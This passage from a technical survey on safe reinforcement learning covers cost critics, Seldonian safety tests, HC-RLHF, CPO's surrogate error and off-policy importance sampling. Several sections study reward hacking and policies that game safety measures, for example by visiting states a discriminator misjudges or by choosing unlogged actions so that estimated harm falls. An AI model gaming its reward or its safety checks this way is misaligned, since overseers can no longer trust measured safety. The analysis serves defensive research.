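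The factor $\beta$ rises when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured on recent trajectories and falls when it is above. The update also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$, where $n$ counts the updates, so that the extra cost and the protection it provides eventually disappear and the critic can converge to the true value.

Gao and colleagues added MICE to both algorithms and trained them on four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six runs each. MICE reduced violations overall and stayed within the limit throughout training on the speed-limit tasks. The critic's error also moved close to zero.

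A further comparison suggests that it matters where the extra cost is added. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 everywhere, the agents earned less reward. A constant of 5 also led to more violations than a constant of 3, so raising the cost estimate everywhere does not reliably make an agent safer.

The paper also proves a limit on how far one update can exceed the constraint, but the limit is too loose to be useful. It includes the term

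$$\frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varphi$ restricts how much the policy may change and $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage in any state. With the experiment's settings of $\varphi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this comes to about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 1, the theorem allows a cost about 1,400 above a limit of 25, less the total extra cost from the memory.

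The agent can't learn from the memory about a kind of danger it has never met. The adjustment to $\beta$ has the same limitation, because it compares the critic with costs on the agent's own recent trajectories. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing datasets when unsafe experience is hard to collect, which would help with dangers that others have already recorded.

### Testing a policy on data that did not select it

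CAL and MICE are both designed to improve the estimate that training uses. Another approach is to train with an imperfect estimate, then check the finished policy on data that wasn't used to choose it. In the example with two actions, the estimate for the chosen action averaged 9. A second, independent estimate for the same action would be 8 or 12 with equal probability, so it would average 10.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) build this idea into a general framework in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a policy is unacceptable, such as its expected cost minus the limit, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. A Seldonian algorithm $a$, which turns a dataset $D$ into a policy, must satisfy

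$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

A typical algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate an upper bound on $g$ for that candidate, by a method that gives too low a bound with probability at most $\delta$.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

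The proof is short. The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if the candidate's true $g$ is above zero while its upper bound is at or below zero. In that case the bound is too low, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The proof holds however the algorithm found the candidate, as long as it didn't use the test data to find it.

"No solution found" counts as safe, so there must be a safe fallback. UMass' *AI Safety*, a web page by the same research group, explains that the framework still allows some failures because an algorithm that required certainty could never act.

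Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a calculator that sets the insulin dose before a meal, and the constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common than the existing one did. A comparison algorithm reweighted the logged data to estimate every policy's performance and picked the policy with the best estimate. It often chose policies that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised it. The Seldonian version never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. (Reweighted logs can mislead even a held-out test, for reasons that belong with importance weighting.)

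The probability $\delta$ limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe policy. It doesn't directly limit the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose a team runs the procedure 100 times with $\delta=0.1$, and 90 of the candidates are slightly unsafe. If 10% of the unsafe candidates and half of the safe ones pass, the procedure returns nine unsafe policies and five safe ones. The guarantee holds because only 9% of the runs returned an unsafe policy, but 64% of the returned policies are unsafe, so good candidate selection still matters. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that someone else has already trained.

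### The safety test applied to language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues apply this framework to chatbots in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, keeps the separate reward and cost models of Safe RLHF and requires the average cost of a model's responses to be at most zero. It sets aside 4,000 prompts for the safety test. The trained model answers them, and the program calculates

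$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation, $m$ is the number of prompts and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. With $\delta=0.1$ and 4,000 prompts, $U$ is about 0.02 standard deviations above the average. The model passes if $U$ is zero or less.

Training uses a stricter constraint than the test, because a model tends to look safer on the prompts it has trained on. HC-RLHF adds a margin, several times the size of the statistical uncertainty, to the average training cost, which makes the finished model more likely to pass the test.

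The experiments used three models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. In each case, the cost model classified fewer responses as harmful after HC-RLHF than after Safe RLHF. A separate language model from OpenAI also compared responses from the two larger models on 100 test prompts:

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
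| | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF did better in every comparison, but with 100 prompts, neither of its leads on harmlessness is statistically significant at the 5% level.

To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with resampled training sets of 1,000 examples. Every candidate passed the safety test and was also safe on a large separate dataset. Thirty independent successes would be just enough to rule out a failure rate above 10%, but these runs were not independent because they resampled the same data. More importantly, training produced only candidates that were safe by this measure, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test would catch an unsafe one.

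Another experiment lowered the limit on Llama3.2-3B's average cost in steps from 0 to −12. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per setting is too few to establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF's stricter constraint during training could also explain the difference, even if the final test contributed nothing.

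### What the guarantee takes for granted

The safety test corrects for selection, but it still relies on the developers' definition of safety. In HC-RLHF, this is the average cost that a learned model assigns over a fixed distribution of prompts.

Because the constraint applies to an average, it still allows the safety compensation described earlier, however many prompts the test uses.

A subtler problem is that the cost model's zero has no fixed meaning. The model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, labeled by which is more harmful, and its training objective depends only on the difference between their costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every response would fit the comparisons equally well, but far fewer chatbots would pass a limit of zero. Safe RLHF has additional training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu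 and colleagues left these terms out, so their training objective doesn't tie zero to the boundary between safe and harmful, and passing the test doesn't establish that a chatbot is safe, even if the test is statistically sound.

The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues say this assumption may fail, because harmful requests that were rare in the data may become common and users may reword them to avoid detection. Releasing the model can itself change the prompts, because users can react to its refusals.

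### Choosing the statistical bound

HC-RLHF's t-test assumes that the average cost is approximately normally distributed. This is reasonable for thousands of prompts with varied costs, but it fails badly for rare yes-or-no violations. If 100 samples contain no violations, their average and standard deviation are both zero, so the t-test's upper bound on the violation rate is also zero, even though violations could still occur.

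Two other methods avoid this. The exact bound is the one behind the "rule of three" in the previous section. Hoeffding's inequality works for any independent costs in a known range, and for costs between 0 and 1 it adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2m)}$ to the average. With $\delta=0.05$, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound after 100 clean samples | Clean samples needed to certify a rate of 0.02 |
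|---|---|---|
| t-test | 0 | 2 |
| Exact bound | 0.03 | 149 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.12 | 3,745 |

Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 0.01 and a policy's true rate is just above it. The policy has a 37% chance of producing 100 clean samples and passing the t-test, although $\delta$ is supposed to limit that chance to 5%. Thomas and colleagues use the term "quasi-Seldonian" for algorithms that rely on reasonable but false assumptions, as the t-test does here. The exact bound is the best choice when every outcome is a yes or a no. For other bounded costs, Hoeffding's inequality is safer than the t-test, but it needs much more data and rejects many safe policies.

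### Why a test set wears out

When a candidate fails, developers will naturally change some settings, train another one and test again. If they reuse the same test data, the test becomes part of the selection procedure. Suppose they submit up to 20 unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, and release the first that passes. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that they release an unsafe policy. They would be choosing it because of a favourable error in its estimate, as the agent did with its two actions.

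One solution is to fix the number of attempts $K$ in advance and run each test with a failure probability of $\delta/K$. The chance that any of the $K$ bounds is too low is then at most $K\times\delta/K=\delta$. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses this argument to choose safely among $K$ thresholds on the same data. The number of samples needed can grow slowly with $K$. With the exact bound, certifying a violation rate of 0.02 takes 149 samples without violations for one attempt and 297 for 20 attempts.

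This works for repeated submissions if the developers learn only that a candidate failed. If they also see which prompts it failed on, they can train the next candidate on those prompts. The next candidate may then pass because it has learned those particular prompts, and dividing $\delta$ by the number of submissions doesn't correct for that.

Checking one candidate repeatedly as results come in causes a similar problem, because each check is another opportunity to pass by chance. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) measures this effect in a simulation with 1,000 runs, using candidates whose true success rates were slightly below the required threshold. When a test designed to be used once was repeated after each new result, it accepted the candidates in 56 runs at a true rate of 0.890 and in 190 at 0.899.

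Correcting for repeated looks increases the number of results a test needs. To accept a good candidate with a success rate of 0.98, the uncorrected test typically needed 54 results, a corrected exact test needed 240, and a method based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,461.

Testing every candidate on fresh data would restore the guarantee for each test, but the risk still accumulates over a series of releases. If a company releases a new model every month, and each release has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe release in a year is 72%. For systems that repeatedly modify themselves, *SGM* (2025) warns against presenting a guarantee for each use as a guarantee for the system's lifetime.

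## When a new policy visits different states

A held-out test checks a finished policy on data that resemble its intended use. During training, however, an algorithm has to judge each new policy before anyone has run it, using states that an older policy visited. If the new policy visits different states, even unlimited data from the old one may not help much in predicting how much harm it will do there.

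### The exact change in cost

Let $V_C^\pi(s)$ be the expected discounted cost if policy $\pi$ starts in state $s$. Let $Q_C^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected cost if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The cost advantage is the difference,

$$A_C^\pi(s,a)=Q_C^\pi(s,a)-V_C^\pi(s),$$

so an action with an advantage of 3 adds 3 to the cost that $\pi$ would normally incur from that state.

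Now let a new policy $\pi'$ choose the actions, but keep scoring them with the old policy's advantages. At each step, the average advantage equals the average of

$$C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})-V_C^\pi(s_t).$$

When we discount these terms and add them up, each positive $V_C^\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels the negative one from the next step. Only the total discounted cost and $-V_C^\pi(s_0)$ remain. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, so $V_C^\pi(s_0)$ averages to $J_C(\pi)$, and the sum equals $J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)$. Adding up over states instead of time, as before, gives the performance-difference identity:

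$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Achiam and colleagues state this identity for reward and credit a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford. It holds exactly, however different the two policies are. But it is hard to use because the average is over $d^{\pi'}$, the states that the new policy visits, and the algorithm has no samples from those states yet.

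### The old policy's states as a substitute

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages over the old policy's states instead. To update policy $\pi_k$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward that satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi_k}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\le d.$$

The left-hand side, called the surrogate cost, differs from the exact formula only in using $d^{\pi_k}$ instead of $d^{\pi}$. The two agree for very small policy changes because the error shrinks faster than the change itself. Tangri and Calliess make the same substitution in their 2026 method, Canary.

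To keep the changes small, CPO adds a second condition, called a trust region. It limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new action probabilities differ from the old ones:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k)[s]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}.$$

The average of this divergence over the old policy's states must be at most $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy then satisfies

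$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the cost limit, $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The remaining symbol, $\epsilon_C$, is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state:

$$\epsilon_C=\max_s\Big|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\Big|.$$

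The proof has three steps. A change in action probabilities can shift the visitation distribution by at most

$$\sum_s\big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]\big],$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. A standard inequality caps the average total variation at $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. Finally, each unit of shifted visits can change the average advantage by at most $\epsilon_C$, and the identity divides that average by $1-\gamma$. Multiplying the three factors gives the allowance.

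With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the allowance is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, as it was for MICE, whose guarantee builds on this theorem. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so with a limit of 5, the theorem adds no information unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. If $\epsilon_C=1$, the trust region would have to be about two million times smaller to guarantee an excess of at most 1.

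Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma=0.995$ and cost limits between 0.1 and 10 in their experiments. That discount factor raises the allowance to about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. They also derived an update that would keep the true cost within the limit by adding a multiple of the square root of the divergence to the surrogate. They rejected it because the penalty becomes so steep for discount factors near 1 that the policy would hardly change.

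### A fork in the road

Suppose a robot starts every episode at a fork between a narrow corridor and an open route, and stays on whichever it picks. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fork makes up 1% of its discounted visits. The old policy takes the corridor 5% of the time. In the corridor, it touches a wall on 10% of steps, and each touch has a cost of 1. The open route has zero cost.

A new policy takes the corridor 55% of the time. The divergence at the fork is

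$$0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.05}+0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.95}\approx 0.98,$$

which is large. But the trust region limits the average over all visits, and if the robot behaves as before everywhere else, the average is only 0.0098. With $\delta=0.01$, the trust region allows the change, although visits to the corridor rise elevenfold, from 5% to 54% of discounted time.

CPO still accounts for the corridor. The surrogate multiplies the higher probability of entering by the old policy's full expected cost inside, which is 9.9. The surrogate therefore rises from 0.50 to 5.45. This equals the new policy's true cost, and CPO would reject the update if the limit were 5.

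The surrogate is inaccurate when the robot also changes how it drives inside the corridor. Suppose the new policy touches the wall on 12.5% of steps instead of 10%, and the limit is 6.

| Policy | Average divergence | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes the corridor more often | 0.00983 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Also touches the wall more often | 0.00999 | 5.57 | 6.81 |

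The last policy stays inside the trust region and meets the limit according to the surrogate, but its true cost exceeds that limit. The surrogate counts the worse driving only for the 5% of time that the old policy spent in the corridor, while the new policy drives that way 54% of the time. The average divergence has the same flaw, because it also gives the corridor a weight of only 5%.

The true cost exceeds the limit by 0.81, while the theorem allows an excess of about 6,900, since $\epsilon_C$ is 4.95 at the fork. The inequality for the shift in visits accounts for little of this gap, because it allows a total shift of about 1.24 and the actual shift is 0.99. Most of the gap comes from converting the divergence into total variation, and from applying the fork's large advantage to every state whose visits changed, even though the fork itself gets no more visits than before.

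All these figures assume that the algorithm knows the old policy's costs exactly. In a batch of 30 episodes, however, there is a 21% chance that the old policy never enters the corridor. A cost critic might then predict no cost there, and as with Route B, the algorithm would discover its mistake only after the collisions. (The cost underestimates that Gao and colleagues measured in CPO's critic would add to this error.)

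### How well CPO works in practice

An algorithm with a loose guarantee can still perform well. In the original experiments, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on all the tasks, and almost exactly at the limit for the simplest robot. If an update violates the constraint so badly that no permitted step can satisfy it again, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

Achiam and colleagues also made the constraint stricter on most tasks. They trained a network to estimate the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and added this probability to the recorded cost. This almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors. But like the memory in MICE, the predictor learns only from dangers the agent has met.

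CPO also checks each proposed update and shrinks it until the estimated cost meets the constraint. That check can't reveal the problem in the corridor, because it uses the same samples from the old policy.

A later paper, *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022), cites the Safety Gym results of Ray and colleagues as evidence that approximations like CPO's can lead to poor constraint satisfaction. Its method first calculates the best action probabilities that satisfy the constraint, then trains the network to imitate them. This avoids some of CPO's approximations, and the paper reports much better constraint satisfaction. But the method still estimates the cost that follows each action by assuming the old policy takes over afterwards, so the estimate can be wrong if the new policy behaves differently later.

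Researchers who train language models face the same problem with reward. A response can contain thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and each one changes the context for the rest. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version of the bound in which the response length $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the error can grow with the square of the length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with 4,096 tokens and a divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The classical bound on the error is then 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1.

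That paper proposes leaving a whole response out of the update if any token in it exceeds the divergence limit. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets tighter limits on early tokens, because those tokens affect everything that follows, and also limits the accumulated change. For the robot, a rule like this would restrict changes at the fork more than changes at the end of the corridor.

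### Limiting visits instead of actions

Another option is to limit the change in state visits directly. *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization* (2020) studied penalties on the divergence between two policies' visitation distributions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for such a penalty as a defence against reward hacking.

Designers use a proxy reward when they can't specify the true one. The proxy may have a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the states and actions visited by a trusted base policy, such as a model of human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This can happen because the new policy may visit different states, where the correlation may not hold.

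Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}-1\right],$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time in which policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. At the fork, raising the chance of entering the corridor from 5% to 55% gives a divergence of 5.2. Measuring the same change by action probabilities and averaging over the old policy's visits gives only 0.05.

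The measure is also smaller when a new policy spends less time near hazards than when it spends more. If a robot spends 20% of its time among hazards, halving that share produces a divergence of 0.06 and doubling it produces 0.25.

Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the policy's improvements over the base policy in each reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

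$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\Big).$$

With $r=0.8$ and a divergence of 5.2, the proxy reward has to rise by about 1.4 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. The theorem also applies to costs, since a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. The theorem requires that the new policy visit only states that the base policy sometimes visits.

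Experiments tested the idea in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. An agent trained on it stopped its car on the motorway ramp, which let traffic on the main road move quickly but left the cars behind it waiting indefinitely. In another environment, an agent gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy emphasised the price of the insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities, but it moved the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

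The remaining environments were a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out political costs, a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the training of a chatbot. Here are the median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty of each type:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
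| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The advantage is large for glucose and tomatoes and small for traffic. The table somewhat favors penalties on visits, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried four versions of them and only two of the penalty on actions. In traffic, the two versions that counted only states did worse than both versions of the penalty on actions. The researchers also chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which wouldn't be available in a real application.

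The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the model doesn't influence which prompt it receives and its response is its only action. The approaches can differ when a model holds a longer conversation or uses tools, because its earlier actions affect what it sees next.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on action probabilities can't guarantee improvement in every environment. Their counterexample relies on a small change that the agent repeats at many steps. Suppose a robot starts in a safe area and has a 1% chance per step of leaving it for good. With $\gamma=0.99$, it spends 50% of its discounted time outside. Raising the chance to 2% increases that share to 66%, although the KL divergence at each step inside is only 0.004.

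This result is compatible with CPO's theorem, which limits the shift in state visits by limiting the change in actions. CPO's bound grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the permitted change in actions must shrink to keep the same guarantee. A penalty chosen without knowing the environment can't adapt this way.

### The difficulty of measuring visits

An algorithm can calculate action probabilities from the policy itself, but it has to estimate visits from samples. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to tell whether a state and action came from the new policy or the base policy. A perfect discriminator would reveal the ratio of the two policies' visits, which is 11 in the corridor. (Corrections for old data use similar ratios and inherit the same difficulty.)

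The estimated ratios can become extremely large, so Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate the divergence. This keeps training stable, but the cap limits the penalty most in states that the base policy hardly ever visits, where the penalty should be strongest.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original discriminator had received too little training. Policies still visited states that the base policy never visited, though the penalty there should have been prohibitive. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. But accuracy improves slowly this way, because their bound on the average error shrinks at best with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes at least 16 times as much data.

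Liu and colleagues also propose training the policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In states the base policy never visits, the correlation does not constrain the reward, so the worst case there is unlimited. This method did better than the original in worst-case tests. But in the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar states for any policy, and Liu and colleagues could not tell whether there were none or whether it had missed rare ones.

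A policy can therefore also game a penalty on the states it visits, by going to unfamiliar states that the discriminator misclassifies as familiar. This penalty is still better than a limit on actions when small changes in behaviour accumulate over many steps, as they do in insulin dosing. For a robot with a short task, a limit on actions is simpler and may be enough.

### Learned costs away from their data

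In the cases so far, the recorded costs were correct in every state the agent visited. When nobody can write down a cost function, engineers may have to learn one from examples, and the learned costs can be wrong when a new policy visits different states.

One source of examples is expert demonstrations. If the experts detour around part of a room, an algorithm can infer that the area is forbidden. But if they had no reason to go near another part, their behaviour doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Another source is preferences, where people compare two trajectories and say which is safer.

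Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned reward with a small average error on the base policy's data correlates well with the true reward on that data. The same is true of a learned cost, and in both cases the result applies only to the base policy's data. Suppose a learned cost is correct on the open route but wrong by 1 on every step in the corridor. Its mean squared error is 0.05 on the old policy's data and 0.54 on the new policy's, because the new policy spends more of its steps in the corridor. A test on the old data would not reveal this increase.

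A learned cost can also mislead on familiar data. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, examine the standard way of learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people prefer trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))}},$$

where $\hat C$ is the learned total cost. Training adjusts $\hat C$ to fit people's choices. As in Safe RLHF, labels that mark individual trajectories as safe or unsafe tie a learned cost of zero to the limit.

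A model can learn from these data how trajectories rank by cost without learning their average cost. Suppose five trajectories have true costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and the limit is 5. Their average cost is 10, which violates the limit. A model could assign them costs of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 2, which rank all five correctly and put only the last above zero. The average of these assigned costs is −1.6, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

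Li and colleagues argue that such extreme costs are common because one accident often leads to others. For example, a robot is more likely to be in a dangerous position after hitting an obstacle. They find that the standard model tends to produce a more symmetric distribution of costs, which understates the average.

Their remedy, a "dead zone", trains the model to give unsafe trajectories costs above some positive number rather than merely above zero. If the last trajectory received a cost of 12, the average would be 0.4 and the violation would show. They prove that the dead zone gives the learned costs a heavier upper tail, and report that it improves safety in experiments.

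The proof doesn't show that the new tail is the right size. If the last trajectory's true cost were 6 instead of 40, the true average would be 3.2, within the limit. The labels and ranking would be the same as before, so a dead zone that produced a cost of 12 would reject a safe policy. The method is useful when underestimating harm is the greater risk, but the designer still has to choose how much caution to add.

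Li and colleagues first train the cost function on existing comparisons, then refine it with new feedback while the policy learns. The second stage addresses a change in visited states more directly, because it can supply labels for states the policy has only recently begun to visit.

### When the environment changes

How often the robot visits each state can also change while the policy stays the same. Suppose the floor at the fork becomes wet, and the robot slides into the corridor on 10% of its attempts to take the open route. The old policy now enters the corridor 14.5% of the time instead of 5%, and its expected cost rises from 0.50 to 1.44. A limit on policy changes can't prevent this increase, because the policy hasn't changed.

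Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, require the constraint to hold for every environment in a specified set. Their algorithm estimates which of these environments is worst for the current policy, improves the policy's worst-case reward within a trust region, and then adjusts the policy to meet the constraint in the worst case.

A version of the performance-difference bound holds in this setting, but it is harder to use than CPO's because the worst environment depends on the policy. For example, a wet floor may be the greatest danger for a robot that drives fast, while a weak battery may be worse for one that takes long detours. The algorithm therefore uses the current policy's worst environment in place of the next policy's, which adds another approximation.

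The set also allows the worst case in each state independently. If any floor might be wet, the policy has to cope with all of them being wet at once, which can make it more cautious than necessary. The guarantee doesn't cover wet floors if the designers never considered them.

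## Reweighted logs and policies that avoid the evidence

If a robot enters a dangerous corridor too often, its collisions eventually show it. A hospital can't test a treatment policy that way. It has only records of what its doctors did, which analysts reweight to estimate what a new policy would have caused. This method is sound for a policy that someone wrote down before looking at the records. It can fail badly when an optimiser picks the policy by its reweighted estimate, because the optimiser can get a low estimate of harm by choosing actions that the records don't contain.

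### Importance sampling

Let $\pi_0$ be the behaviour policy, which produced the log, and $\pi$ the new policy. Episode $i$ has a total cost of $c_i$ and an importance weight of

$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

A trajectory's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The starting-state probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the analyst doesn't need to know them. If the behaviour policy turns left in 20% of episodes and the new policy always turns left, each logged left turn gets a weight of 5 and each right turn a weight of 0.

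Ordinary importance sampling averages the weighted costs:

$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i c_i.$$

To see why this is right on average, write $p_\pi(\tau)$ and $p_0(\tau)$ for the trajectory probabilities. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[w\,c]=\sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)}\,c(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,c(\tau)=J_C(\pi).$$

The argument needs coverage, because the ratio is undefined for a trajectory that the behaviour policy never produces. It also needs the policy being evaluated not to depend on the log. Setting every cost to 1 in the same formula shows that the weights average 1 over all possible logs.

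Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Self-normalisation produces a weighted average of the logged costs, so the estimate always lies between the lowest and highest of them. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows, and the variance is often lower than without self-normalisation. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) reports that self-normalisation reduced the error in some settings with very large weights and slightly increased it in others.

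### How few episodes may count

Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy follows one fixed sequence. On average, only one episode in 1,048,576 matches that sequence, and each matching episode gets a weight of 1,048,576. The ordinary estimate is right on average, but a log of 1,000 episodes has a 99.9% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated cost is zero.

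Having many possible actions has a similar effect. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) considers a recommender that picks with equal probability among the 10 best of 10,000 items. If the logged recommendations were chosen uniformly at random, only one in a thousand has any weight. A behaviour policy that concentrates on items with high estimated rewards gives much more accurate results, although it may leave out some of the 10 best.

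The effective sample size describes how evenly the weight is spread:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted episodes is 100. If ten episodes have a weight of 10 and the rest have zero, it is 10. If one has a weight of 91, nine have a weight of 1 and the rest have zero, it is 1.2. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the data. But the measure depends only on the weights, so it doesn't show whether all the costly episodes have a weight of zero.

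### A danger with zero weight

A hypothetical robot starts half its episodes in a crowded aisle and half in a clear one. In the crowded aisle it has five actions, and the behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.2. The log contains four crowded episodes, one for each of the first four actions, and all four had a cost of 1.

A new policy that always takes the fifth action in the crowded aisle gives these episodes a weight of zero. Suppose the log also contains four episodes from the clear aisle, each with a cost of 0.2. The new policy behaves exactly as the old one did in the clear aisle, so each of these four episodes has a weight of 1. The table compares this policy with one that always takes the first action in the crowded aisle. The last column assumes that the fifth action also has a cost of 1.

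| Action in the crowded aisle | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the log | (5 × 1 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.725 | 5.8 / 9 = 0.64 | 0.6 |
| Fifth, not in the log | (0 + 4 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.1 | 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 | 0.6 |

The ordinary estimate treats the crowded episodes as if they had zero cost. The self-normalised estimate leaves them out and averages the cost over the clear-aisle episodes only. If the fifth action had a cost of 10, the true cost would be 5.1, but neither estimate would change.

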